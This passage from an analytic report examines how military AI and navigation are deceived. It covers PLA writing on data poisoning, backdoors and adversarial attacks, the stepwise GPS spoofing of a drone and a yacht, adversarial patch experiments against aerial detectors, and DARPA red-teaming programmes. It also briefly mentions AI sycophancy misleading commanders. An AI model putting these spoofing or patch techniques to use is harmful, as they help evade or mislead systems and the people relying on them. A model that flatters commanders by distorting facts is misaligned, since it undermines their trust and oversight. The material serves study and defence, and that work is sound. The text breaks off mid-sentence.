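In May 2025 the PLA Daily set out a plan for "counter-AI" operations. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* summarises it in English. The plan has three targets, which are the same three things that Chinese authors consider essential to intelligentized warfare. The last column applies them to an enemy drone hunting a Chinese tank:

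| Target | Methods | Possible effect on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Plant corrupted examples, send junk data, and use coatings and emitters to imitate another vehicle's radar, heat and visual signature, or even its engine vibration | It registers the tank as a truck |
| Algorithms | Craft inputs that exploit the model's weak points and send it on fruitless searches | It keeps searching an empty wood |
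| Computing power | Strike data centres and links, or flood the area with electromagnetic noise | The computers that process its video fall behind |

The newspaper recommended attacking all three at once, which makes sense against a system with backups. A drone that loses its link to a data centre may still be able to use its own software to recognise a tank, but not if the tank is also disguised as a truck.

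The targets roughly match the weaknesses that PLA Daily writers described by 2020, so nearly the same list can serve as a warning about China's own AI and as a plan for attacking another country's. A 2024 study by PLA researchers, also cited by Defense One, lists data pollution, backdoors and adversarial attacks among the methods.

Chinese interest in such attacks predates the plan. In 2019 one author in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample cited the January 2018 drone attack on Russian bases in Syria, where Russian troops used electronic warfare to take control of 6 of the 13 drones. The author considered the takeover a prototype of "attacking the mind and controlling the brain". It is a better example of taking over a drone through its signals than of fooling a recognition model, and advocates of autonomy could also cite the case.

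Pei and Shi (2026), of the PLA's National Defense University, predicted that "algorithm confrontation" would become more important in 2026. Chinascope, a website that summarises Chinese publications in English, describes a 1 January 2026 article on electronic warfare with AI. Its author expects decoys to make opponents waste their fire while the real forces move through the gaps. To protect China's own forces, the author proposes rapid frequency changes, stronger encryption and spare communication links, which all help keep people connected to their machines.

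Chinese companies sell equipment for this kind of deception. Defense One mentions camouflage that works against radar, heat sensors and cameras, and inflatable copies of radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. The advertisements suggest there is a market, but they don't show how well the products work against a modern recognition model.

### The exercises with decoys

Defense One describes two exercises in which Chinese forces practised with decoys. In one, at the Zhurihe training grounds in the Gobi Desert, a "Blue" force attacked the artillery of a "Red" force at night and appeared to destroy it. But the Red commander had spread decoy guns over the range, along with "professional stand-ins" that imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had picked out these false targets, and when Blue fired at them, it revealed where its own guns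 were. Blue had lost more than half its firing units by the time the controllers stopped the exercise.

Suppose, for example, that Red has 12 guns and 36 decoys, and Blue can't tell them apart. On average, only one Blue shot in four is aimed at a real gun, but every shot gives Red a chance to locate the Blue gun that fired it. If Blue learns to reject half of the decoys, the share aimed at real guns rises only to two in five.

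In the other exercise, in August 2023, an air force drone regiment mixed real and false targets, and its pilots had to tell them apart.

Defense One names no source for either exercise, so both accounts are secondhand. The explanation of what happened at Zhurihe comes from the Red commander, who won and had reason to praise the trick. The account doesn't separate the AI's mistakes from those of the people using it. The AI only assisted with targeting, so Blue's officers probably approved the targets, in which case the decoys fooled them too. The drone regiment was testing its pilots' judgment, but Defense One doesn't report how well they did.

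### What the writers conclude

Most writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample want people to stay in command. One writes that giving machines total autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race". Their main arguments are that people must still design and manage the machines, that war is a conflict between people, and that machines lack human creativity. Pollpeter and Kerrigan don't report any of them arguing, as Starck and colleagues do, that a person must stay in the loop to catch the enemy's tricks.

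The nearest equivalent is the claim that people are better than machines at finding an AI's weaknesses. The author who warned of disaster also makes this claim, but about the enemy's AI, and sees a role for human ingenuity in "degrading, controlling, and destroying intelligent weapons and equipment". On this view, AI's weaknesses are a reason to keep clever people in the army, though not necessarily to have them approve each strike.

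More recent writing comes closer to the American argument. In April 2025 the PLA Daily warned that commanders could come to depend on AI and make the biases in its training data worse. It recommended adding deception to simulations and war games so that officers practise spotting and overruling bad advice, much as Hay proposes for the US Army. According to Defense One, the PLA still starts from having a human in the loop. In 2024 Lieutenant General He Lei urged tight limits on AI in war and said people must keep authority over life and death. An author of the same name, probably the same officer, had predicted in the PLA Daily in 2019 that autonomous systems would replace people wherever they could. The two positions are compatible if the general expects machines to do most of the fighting under human orders.

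Other authors want the PLA to adopt AI faster. Two authors from an air defence brigade describe a system that would receive a list of targets, assign weapons to them and finish by "autonomously closing the kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. *智能化战争的攻防问题与发展动向* ("Attack and defence in intelligentized warfare"), a journal article by Tong and Huang (2024), examines how intelligent forces attack and defend. It treats an enemy's AI as a reason to field more AI, and concludes that China should build up both abilities more quickly.

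China's leadership supports this view. In *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* ("Chinese military confirms the leading role of AI in future wars"), Sizov (2026) reports that Xi called in July 2026 for wider military use of AI and autonomous technology. The director of the PLA's Army Engineering University then argued in the journal *China Military Science* that AI should automate decisions in real time. A second article in the same issue made a more modest proposal, that algorithms should help commanders process information and make plans.

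The Chinese experts Bresnick cites worry about jammed links between drones and their ground stations, and about poor communications under water. Some of them conclude, like Heins and Swope, that drones need more autonomy, while others would rather improve the links. A more autonomous drone has to spot deception by itself. In a 2024 study that Defense One mentions, researchers designed a way for underwater drones to recognise and ignore acoustic decoys when they attack a ship.

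Most of the remedies in Bresnick's study are technical, such as networks that keep working after a break-in, systems that trust no user or device by default, and common standards for testing. Here the Chinese authors are closer to the Pentagon's engineers than to Starck and colleagues. But they also say that the PLA lacks good standards for testing AI and that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every possible situation. At least one author explicitly urges caution in using military AI. Most still favour developing it, because they see it as China's best chance of catching up with the United States.

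These are all published opinions, and practice may lag well behind them. Wang and colleagues found many reports of PLA units using AI for logistics and training, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions or coordinate groups of autonomous machines in battle.

### Political and technical reasons for human control

Chinese military writers also have a political reason to keep people in command. Mao Zedong taught that people, rather than weapons, decide wars, and some writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample refer directly to their Marxist and Maoist training. The PLA answers to the Communist Party, so a machine that acted on its own could weaken the Party's control as well as hit the wrong target.

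There is little direct evidence of this second concern. Wang and colleagues found no articles specifically about making military AI "politically reliable", although other parts of the Chinese government regulate what AI may produce. They suggest that the PLA may assume its systems will be loyal. They also found little discussion of AI escaping human control.

Human control should be strictest near the front, where the enemy can arrange what a camera sees, if deception is the main concern, and strictest at the top if the main concern is political. Pollpeter and Kerrigan's findings are closer to the second pattern. Most of the writers they reviewed want people in command of strategy but are willing to accept limited human control of machines in tactical fighting. The need for speed could also explain this, because nobody can approve each move of a swarm. Either way, fear of deception doesn't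 seem to determine where these writers want human control.

The PLA's doubts about its own officers are a reason for it to rely more on AI. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for commanders who struggle with tasks such as judging a situation or handling the unexpected. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study of the PLA's purchase requests, concludes that the PLA wants decision-support systems partly to make up for such weaknesses. FPRI (2025), an American foreign policy institute, describes AI as China's substitute for combat experience and considers this reliance risky. If the PLA doubts its officers' judgment, it can't safely assume that they will notice when an enemy has fooled the AI.

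*China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) argues that the PLA Daily may no longer be able to keep its long-standing promise to commanders. The newspaper published differing views in the autumn of 2026. On 1 October, *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms"; PLA Daily, 2026) argued that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons had not changed war by technology alone. Three weeks later, *把握军事智能化发展时与势* ("Grasping the moment and momentum of military intelligentization"; PLA Daily, 2026) opened with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology changes how armies fight, often against their commanders' will.

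AI models may also mislead commanders without any enemy deception, by altering facts to suit their biases. In June the PLA Daily called this a "severe threat", as Liu (2026) reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. An enemy who knew what a commander expected could exploit this by planting evidence that confirmed it. In November, the newspaper's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) ("A look at uncertainty in intelligentized command") warned that AI had hidden uncertainty at every stage of command rather than removing it. On 3 December, the newspaper's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026) ("How command skills can meet the challenge of algorithms") called human wisdom irreplaceable because people understand complex situations, make value judgments and bear the final responsibility.

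Under a proposal from late November, a commander could keep that responsibility but lose much of the ability to check the machine. Zhang and Meng (2026), in *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* ("Understanding the change in ways of thinking in intelligentized warfare"), want people to make the judgments and machines to do the calculations. They expect drones, soldiers and command posts to share information, and the rest to keep working if an enemy knocks out the command post. But they also want algorithms to assess how reliable each report is, discard what looks like noise, and give the commander a cleaned and ranked selection. If an enemy caused the filter to discard the one report that exposed a decoy, the commander would make the final decision without seeing that report.

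## GPS spoofing incidents and their effect on military trust

Armed forces have much more experience with satellite navigation interference than with attacks on recognition models. Since 2011, false or drowned-out GPS signals have affected drones, ships, airliners and guided weapons. Much of this was jamming rather than spoofing, and public accounts don't always distinguish the two.

### The American drone that Iran captured

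In December 2011 Iranian state television showed an almost undamaged American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth surveillance drone that the CIA had been operating remotely. An anonymous Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's link to its operators, which made it switch to an autopilot that relied on GPS to fly home to Afghanistan. The engineer said Iran then sent false coordinates, so the drone landed in Iran as if it had reached its own base.

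If the engineer's account is true, Iran first cut the drone off from its operators and then spoofed its GPS, so nobody could have corrected the error. But only the capture is certain. A senior American official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous". Silicon UK's *Iranians Claim Hack Brought Down US Drone Spy Plane* reports that the US military blamed a malfunction, and Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, also doubted the engineer's story.

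The main technical objection, which Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) explain in *Drone Hack*, is that the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to forge. Some experts suggested that Iran could have jammed those signals and spoofed the civilian ones, but this would work only if the designers had programmed the drone to fall back on civilian GPS.

By July 2012 neither the CIA nor the Department of Defense had explained how Iran got the drone intact, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012). Neither side's word is conclusive, because Iran had a reason to exaggerate its skill and American officials had a reason to deny a weakness.

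### Two experiments by the University of Texas

Shepard and colleagues, who worked at the University of Texas at Austin, wanted to know how hard it would be to spoof a drone that used ordinary civilian GPS. The US Department of Homeland Security invited them to try at White Sands Missile Range on 19 June 2012. Their target was an unmodified Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter drone of a type that police use. It hovered on autopilot about 18 metres above the ground, 620 metres from the spoofer. The attack had four steps:

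1. The spoofer received the real GPS signals and calculated copies of them.
2. It broadcast the copies so that they lined up with the real signals to within a few metres at the drone's antenna, but too weakly to affect the receiver.
3. It raised the power until the copies were slightly stronger than the real signals, and the receiver began to follow them.
4. It shifted the copies, and the position that the receiver calculated shifted too.

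The false GPS signals indicated that the drone was rising, so the autopilot flew it downwards. The drone had an altimeter, and its software ignored GPS height, but it still used GPS vertical speed to predict the drone's next height, which was enough to force it down. A second sensor therefore gives only partial protection if the false signal still enters the calculation.

The drone was flying itself with a human on the loop, and a safety pilot took manual control just before it hit the ground. The human check worked, but the pilot knew an attack was coming and was close enough to watch the drone directly. An operator 30 kilometres away might have only a map showing the false position.

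The experiment also showed that steering a drone by spoofing is difficult. The attacker must know the drone's true position to the metre at every moment, predict how its autopilot will react, and guess its destination. Causing a crash is much easier. Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers could build a spoofer like theirs within a year, and that a cheap signal simulator would be enough to confuse a commercial drone. These findings provide little evidence about receivers that use encrypted military signals.

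They recommended that civilian drones weighing more than 18 pounds should have to resist or detect spoofing. The Hornet Mini they had just captured weighs about 10 pounds, so the rule would not have covered it.

In June 2013 the team tried a similar attack on a crewed ship, the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht sailing from Monaco to Rhodes. Two students on the upper deck aimed false signals at the yacht's GPS antennas and slowly overpowered the real ones. The navigation system then showed the yacht drifting off course. The crew corrected the apparent error, and each correction took the ship further from its intended track.

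UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* describes how a team led by Todd Humphreys used GPS spoofing to turn a yacht off course without setting off an alarm. The chart showed a straight line while the yacht's wake curved. "The ship actually turned and we could all feel it," Humphreys said. The deviations were only a few degrees, but a ship that sails three degrees off course for 10 kilometres moves about 520 metres sideways. The yacht ended up hundreds of metres from its intended track.

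The yacht's crew had full control of the vessel and carried out the attacker's plan themselves. The safety pilot at White Sands could look at the drone, whereas the crew relied on a chart that the navigation system drew from false data. They could have looked at the wake or compared the chart with a compass, but nothing on the display gave them a reason to. A single voyage with the researchers on board by invitation is weak evidence of how a naval crew on guard against an enemy would perform. Simulator studies of pilots and operators test that more directly.

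Humphreys said the team could have carried out the same attack from miles away. Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course* reports that he considered a ship easier to steer than a drone because an attacker can follow it on radar. He wanted designers to stop autopilots from relying solely on GPS, a criticism of how they navigate rather than of automatic steering itself.

### GPS-guided weapons in Ukraine

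Russia's jamming in Ukraine provides much better evidence about military equipment. The United States and its allies gave Ukraine shells, rockets and bombs that steer themselves to coordinates a person has chosen. They don't choose their own targets, so they aren't autonomous weapons, but their users have delegated navigation to them.

The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments from between autumn 2023 and April 2024, and interviewed officials about them:

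| Weapon | Performance under Russian jamming |
|---|---|
| Excalibur artillery shell | More than 50 per cent hit their targets in early 2023, and fewer than 10 per cent some months later |
| JDAM, a guidance kit for bombs | Within weeks of its introduction in February 2023, bombs were missing by 20 metres to 1.2 kilometres; the hit rate was above 60 per cent for much of the year |
| Rockets from the HIMARS launcher | Still useful, but jamming could make them miss by 15 metres or more |
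| GBU-39 small bomb | Nearly 90 per cent hit their targets |
| Storm Shadow cruise missile | Less vulnerable to jamming, because it also has two other navigation systems |

A crew needs an average of two Excalibur shells for each hit when the hit rate is 50 per cent, but ten when it is 10 per cent, which removes most of the reason to buy an expensive shell. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress of an even steeper fall, from 70 per cent to 6 per cent in six weeks, according to *Russia's jamming of American weapons in Ukraine*.

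The exact figures are uncertain. The Ukrainian assessors cautioned that crews had fired far fewer shells in the later period and that many of them had landed unobserved. If observers saw 20 shells land and only one hit, for example, the true hit rate could plausibly be as high as 25 per cent, which would still be a large fall. Some non-GPS guided shells from other countries also became less effective, for reasons that remain unclear, so jamming may not explain all of Excalibur's decline.

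People noticed the failures but could not correct a rocket in flight. One battalion commander near Bakhmut watched on a reconnaissance drone's video as every HIMARS rocket in a strike missed. Human observation helped only over weeks, as officers compared results and changed their methods.

### Airliners and drones around the Baltic

Russian jamming also affects civilian aircraft far from the front. Nearly 123,000 flights over Poland, the Baltic states, Finland and Sweden experienced interference between January and April 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*. In April, interference affected more than 27 per cent of the region's flights. Six countries took their evidence to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, whose assembly concluded that the interference came from Russia, according to the Latvian Civil Aviation Agency's *ICAO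 Assembly*.

Many airline crews notice GPS interference. Pilots in Lithuania reported 302 cases of GPS jamming between January and early March 2026, according to BNS's *GPS jamming incidents reported by pilots continue in Lithuania, regulator says* (2026). Latvia registered 379 cases of GPS interference in the first four months of the year, 5 per cent fewer than a year earlier (BB.LV's *Latvia Reports Hundreds of GPS Interferences in the Sky* (2026)).

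Pilots can't report interference they don't notice. The airline association IATA avoids this problem by using data that aircraft record automatically. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026) counts about 1.5 million GPS signal losses in 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025. That is about 49 losses per 1,000 flights, though one flight can lose the signal several times. But a successfully spoofed receiver doesn't lose its signal, so this method could miss the most dangerous cases.

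The latest large disturbance, from 21 to 23 November 2026, affected areas around Stockholm, Gotland, Helsinki and Tallinn. Sweden's transport agency found no sign of a natural cause but did not blame a foreign state, according to InternetUA's *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (2026) ("Large-scale GPS disruptions in the Baltic region"). A Danish naval officer suspected Russia. An analyst believed the signal over Stockholm came from a ship that had switched off its tracker, according to Katola's *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (2026). Interference also forced a Finnair flight to break off its approach to Kuopio in Finland, but it landed on time after changing runways.

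Remote pilots have a harder job, as Pawel Korzec, who runs a Polish drone-tracking company, found when he tested DJI consumer drones. In *How to recognise if your drone has been jammed or spoofed*, Korzec (2025) describes how a jammed drone shot off in an arbitrary direction. The satellite icon on the pilot's screen turned red, and switching to manual control helped temporarily, but the receiver took 60 to 90 seconds to recover. Under spoofing, the icon would probably stay white, with fewer satellites listed, perhaps 12 instead of 23. Korzec doubts that many pilots watch that number. Simple spoofing failed, however, because the drones just lost their position, as they did under jamming.

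In spring 2026, Ukrainian attack drones headed for Russian ports came down in the Baltic states. One crashed in Lithuania on 23 March, and two days later others crashed in Latvia and hit a power plant chimney in Estonia. Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński (2026), in *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, consider Russian electronic warfare the likely cause. Ukraine and the Baltic governments have blamed Russia for most such cases, according to Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026).

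It is unclear whether Russia steered these drones or merely jammed them until they got lost, and whether the operators still had a link and could see the error. The German foundation KAS points out that Ukraine had launched hundreds of drones towards north-western Russia and few of them strayed.

### Ships in the Gulf

The largest recent surge began with the war between the United States and Iran on 28 February 2026. Windward's *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat* counts about 978,000 jamming events worldwide in the first quarter of the year, 98 per cent of them in the Gulf region. Jamming affected more than 1,650 ships in the first two weeks of the war. Windward sells ship-tracking services, so it benefits from alarm about jamming. The number of ships is more informative than the number of events, which is hard to interpret because if those 1,650 ships accounted for nearly all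 the events, each ship had around 580.

By August, reports of interference were below their March peak, and UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) rated physical attacks the greater concern. UKMTO, which the Royal Navy runs, had recorded 16 projectile strikes on ships around the Strait of Hormuz in a month. Interference was still recurring in late September, according to the naval information centre JMIC (2026). Harding (2026) reports in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that it affected up to 1,000 ships a day in November.

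Iran is not the only source of the interference. An expert told Lloyd's List that neighbouring countries had switched on their own anti-drone defences, which filled the region with noise. Crewed merchant ships suffer from interference that may be aimed at uncrewed weapons.

The errors can be obvious. Windward describes ships whose tracking signals placed them on land, or in Iranian ports they had never entered. A crew can tell that such a position is false by looking outside. The yacht's crew had no such obvious sign, because the Texas team had shifted the yacht's reported position in small, believable steps.

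The shipping association BIMCO warns in its *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026) that attackers make fake ships appear near a vessel's course on the tracking display, hoping the crew will turn or slow down. It tells crews to prioritize radar and what they can see.

### Navigation without GPS

A weapon can survive the loss of GPS if it has another way to work out its position. The usual backup is inertial navigation, which relies on the weapon's own motion sensors. An enemy can't jam these by radio, but they drift. If an accelerometer has a constant error *b*, the position error after time *t* is:

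½bt²

An error of 0.01 metres per second squared in measured acceleration, about a thousandth of gravity, puts a weapon 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten. A rocket that loses GPS for its last minute may still land close enough to destroy a building, although it would probably miss a narrow bridge. A drone that has to fly for hours needs better sensors or regular corrections.

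Experience in Ukraine fits this only roughly. Inertial units helped guided rockets cope with jamming, with some loss of precision, according to Breaking Defense (2024). But Excalibur and JDAM also have inertial backups, and jamming still badly degraded both. A backup doesn't help much if the enemy jams the weapon early in its flight, or if the software keeps using a corrupted GPS position.

The Storm Shadow missile corrects its drift by comparing the ground below with a stored map. Drones can do the same with a camera and satellite pictures. Neither method needs a radio signal, but a camera can fail in fog or over open sea, and an out-of-date map can give a wrong position. Logan Scott, a signals engineer, told Inside GNSS that designers should check GPS against sensors that a spoofer can't fool in the same way.

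A receiver with two antennas can also detect spoofing by comparing how each signal reaches them. Real satellites are spread across the sky, while a single spoofer's signals all arrive from one direction. Tom Stansell, another engineer whom Inside GNSS interviewed, considered the extra cost trivial for a cruise ship.

Encryption may not protect a drone that switches to civilian GPS when it loses the encrypted signal, as has been suggested of the RQ-170. Drones should instead fall back on inertial or visual navigation, because an enemy can easily spoof civilian GPS.

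### Which decisions followed

The Excalibur shell provides the clearest link between interference and a military decision. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that the United States stopped supplying the shells because so many failed. Ukrainian gunners had already largely stopped using them, partly because each shell took a lot of programming. JDAM's manufacturer instead delivered guidance more resistant to interference in May 2023. Russia then increased its jamming, and JDAM's hit rate reached a low in July.

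Ukraine and the United States responded to the jamming of guided rockets in three ways. Ukrainian forces sent drones to destroy known jammers before firing, and the Americans added equipment to help HIMARS determine its position. In January 2024, Ukraine's military command also asked for M26 cluster rockets, which have no guidance and so don't depend on a signal that can be jammed. The M26 scatters small bombs over a wide area to make up for its poor aim, which makes it less discriminating than a guided rocket.

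The officers behind these decisions still wanted autonomy. Guns that fire unguided shells leave less to a machine, but the officers' complaint was that guided shells missed, and where money and time allowed, they wanted weapons that navigated better by themselves. Lieutenant General Antonio Aguto of the US Army drew the same lesson, telling Defense One (2023) that American equipment had to be "resilient enough and flexible enough" to counter adversaries, who could find an answer to a new weapon within weeks or months.

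Civilian authorities came closer to limiting automation. In October 2025 JMIC advised merchant ships in the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz not to rely entirely on electronic navigation or autopilot. Shipping companies have since retrained crews in traditional navigation. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), gave pilots and air traffic controllers standard phrases for reporting interference. All three measures give people a larger role in checking electronic systems, but they apply to ships and aircraft that already have crews.

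The RQ-170's capture has a much weaker link to policy. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, less than a year after the capture and five months after White Sands, and listed spoofing among the causes of weapon failure. The timing doesn't show that either event influenced the text. The directive called for better design and testing to address spoofing.

The stray drones had the largest political effect. Latvia's defence minister resigned on 10 May 2026 after the prime minister complained that anti-drone systems had arrived too slowly, and the prime minister herself resigned four days later when the defence minister's party left the coalition, according to The Star's *Drone incursions sow fear, chaos along NATO's Baltic and Finnish borders* (2026). The dispute was over how to stop drones and did not concern how much autonomy a drone should have.

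### Distrust of GPS and distrust of autonomy

On this evidence, the incidents mainly lowered trust in GPS. Officers stopped using particular weapons, repaired others and looked for navigation that an enemy couldn't jam. Some, such as General Caine, now use the loss of GPS as an argument for autonomy.

The effect may be wider than these decisions suggest. The analyst Withington said the failure of Excalibur and JDAM could raise questions about others' confidence in such systems. But nobody in these cases measured officers' trust before and after an incident.

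Militaries that distrust GPS also have good reason to distrust autonomous weapons, because a false position shifts the area in which such a weapon is allowed to attack. A Ukrainian drone that strayed into Estonia on its way to a fixed target hit a chimney. If it had instead been ordered to search for tanks on arrival, it might have found Estonian tanks while its software placed them inside Russia.

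## Attacks on machine vision in the laboratory and in the field

The best-known evidence that an enemy could fool a military recognition model is an altered stop sign that a model read as a speed limit sign. Whitty cites such a case, and Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* calls such an experiment the most famous example. The Breaking Defense article reports on a 2019 conference where American defence officials discussed how to attack enemy robots.

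A stop sign is easy to attack, though, because it is flat and still, and drivers approach it from the front. A drone may see a tank from any side or height, through dust or a net. Only a few published experiments come close to those conditions.

### From altered pixels to printed patches

The first adversarial examples existed only as computer files, so an enemy could use one against a drone only by breaking into its computer or data link. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out that an intruder with that access could probably do far more destructive things.

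Researchers then printed altered pictures, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the photographs to a model. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that printing and photography weakened the attack, and that changes of angle and distance weakened it further. Detectors, which have to find an object as well as name it, also generally resist tiny changes better than simple classifiers do, according to *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026).

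The adversarial patch gave attackers more to work with. It covers only a small part of the scene, but its pixels can be as bright and strange as the attacker likes. Researchers also began to design each pattern for many views at once. In simplified notation, the attacker looks for the pattern p that minimises

average over t of S(x, p, t)

Here x is a picture of the vehicle, t is a random change in size, rotation or brightness, and S is the model's score for the vehicle once the pattern p is in the picture. A computer tries many values of t while it adjusts p, so the result doesn't depend on one exact view.

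Whether an attack works still depends on the model. One team hid people from a detector called YOLOv2 with a printed cardboard patch, but Du and colleagues report that attacks on YOLOv2 work poorly against its successor, YOLOv3. Early patches against overhead cameras were tested only digitally, not printed and filmed from the air. One of them cut a detector's performance by 47 per cent, according to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022).

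### Patches seen from the air

Du and colleagues were among the first to test adversarial patches on real cars. They put a printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof, or long strips on the ground around it, and filmed from a building at a height of 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. Without patches, the cars scored above 0.9, and the threshold for detection was 0.5. Roof patches lowered the scores of two cars to 0.315 and 0.396, and the strips lowered another car's score from 0.914 to 0.288.

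A test by Hartnett and colleagues, a group mainly from RAND, had the opposite result. They used a drone to film a Jeep on a desert property in California, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), amid glare, dust and trees. They tried printed patches against four versions of a common detector and called the patches "entirely ineffective".

The two teams gave the attacker different advantages. Du and colleagues designed each patch with hundreds of pictures of the same street or car park, taken from the same height. Hartnett and colleagues used existing aerial and satellite pictures, then filmed the patches at a new site from two or three times as high. An army that had captured an enemy drone could film its own tanks with it and so get closer to Du's conditions, but it couldn't choose the height or the light on the day of the attack. The RAND test was small, with one vehicle and some judgments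 made by eye, so it shows that patches are fragile but not whether a better one would work.

Even Du and colleagues' patches varied a lot in effectiveness. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report average results that they attribute to the Du experiment. In the street, cars with roof patches kept 20 to 34 per cent of their normal score. In the car park one kept 75 per cent, so a car that normally scored 0.9 would still score about 0.67 and be detected. The strips did better than the roof patch in digital tests but worse in the street, so an attacker who relied on the digital tests would have chosen the less effective design.

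Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, used a simulator to separate the effects of height, angle and light. They designed a two-metre decal in colours that a particular printer could reproduce, and counted how often it stopped a model from outlining a vehicle that the model had outlined correctly before. With the camera pointing almost straight down, the results were:

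| Height of the camera | Success rate of the decal |
|---|---|
| 19–30 metres | 69.1% |
| 30–40 metres | 18.2% |
| 40–50 metres | 6.7% |
| 50–63 metres | 3.6% |

Averaged over all heights, the success rate fell from 28.9 per cent within 10 degrees of vertical to 7.4 per cent at 30 to 40 degrees, and to zero beyond 60. Light mattered less. The rate was 17.4 per cent in the morning and 10.8 per cent in the evening. Height matters because each pixel covers more ground from higher up. At a typical height in this simulation, the decal is about 36 pixels wide. At twice that height it would be 18 pixels wide, and the fine parts of the pattern would blur together.

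This range is a problem for a tank crew because a drone diving at 30 metres a second covers the last 30 metres in one second, and it has normally chosen its target by the time it gets that close.

The decal also had little effect on models of a different kind. Against four object detectors, it succeeded at most 2.6 percentage points more often than a control marking of the same size. Many experiments leave out this comparison, although anything on a roof hides part of the vehicle. On one of the models that Shrestha and colleagues designed the decal to fool, it succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time overall, compared with 8.2 per cent for a plain grey square.

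Attacks often look more alarming in the laboratory than in the field because researchers can fit a pattern to a single photograph. Shrestha and colleagues fitted a separate pattern to each of 24 simulated pictures and fooled the model every time, even when they used only printable colours. But a single decal designed for all vehicles worked on 41.7 per cent of the same pictures. The single decal is the more realistic test, because an army has to print its decals before it knows where the drone will be.

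Finally, they stuck the printed decal on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without it. In the 21 pairs that matched the simulated heights, the decal never made the detector miss the vehicle. But if the decal's true success rate were 13.3 per cent, 21 failures in a row would happen 5 per cent of the time. The photographs therefore can't rule out the rate of about 12 per cent that the simulation predicted, and they are even weaker evidence about a full-size tank outdoors.

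### Newer models and extra sensors

Vision-language models, which link pictures to text, might recognise a tank from a description. There is little evidence on how well attacks on them work in aerial images. Shrestha and colleagues included CLIPSeg, a model that outlines whatever a text prompt names, in their tests. Their decals defeated it in 42 to 56 per cent of cases, but an ordinary marking did so in 33 to 37 per cent. When the prompt was "a vehicle seen from above", CLIPSeg outlined no vehicles well enough to make the attack worth testing. CLIPSeg is also far less capable than the large models that can discuss a picture, so the results may not apply to them.

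A second sensor makes hiding harder. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, digitally added patches to pictures of uncrewed attack boats, as a camera on shore would see them. If the attacker knew the detector or a closely related one, the patches hid 18 to 29 per cent of the boats that the detector had found without them. They hid 5 to 8 per cent from a detector of a different design. Glare and spray raised the share of boats hidden by up to 22 percentage points, so bad conditions can help the attacker.

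A boat hidden from the camera still shows up on radar, so a port can sound an alarm whenever the radar detects a boat and the camera doesn't. To avoid that alarm, the attacker must get the camera system to detect the boat but label it harmless, and none of Reifschneider's 420 attempts did this. The test used only 33 to 37 pictures per detector and no real boats. A small attack drone may also have no radar to check its camera against.

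### What DARPA set out to test

In 2019, when most defences worked only against particular attacks, DARPA launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). DARPA describes the programme's aims as a theory of why models are vulnerable and defences against whole categories of attack (DARPA, *GARD*). DARPA also complained that researchers often measured robustness in simplistic ways, so it had them build Armory, a software testbed that runs defences through realistic scenarios. In December 2021 it released testing tools and data to the public (DARPA 2021). GARD also produced APRICOT, a dataset for studying printed patches in real surroundings. These are mainly tools for researchers, not trials of weapons against an enemy.

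Its successor, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), is meant to fill that gap. After six years of work on the subject, DARPA writes in *SABER* that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". This weakens any confident claim about whether an enemy will fool military AI.

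The SABER programme pays a "red team" to play the enemy against complete machines. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), the plan by the army officer who manages the programme, sets out two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle equipped with cameras, thermal sensors, lidar, radar and GPS. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone with an ordinary camera, and perhaps a thermal one, fail a reconnaissance or strike mission. The red team may combine physical tricks with hacking, electronic warfare and attacks on the model. Bastian told SIGNAL Media (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*) that testers had concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors and the data links.

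Bastian scores the red team's effectiveness, R, as follows:

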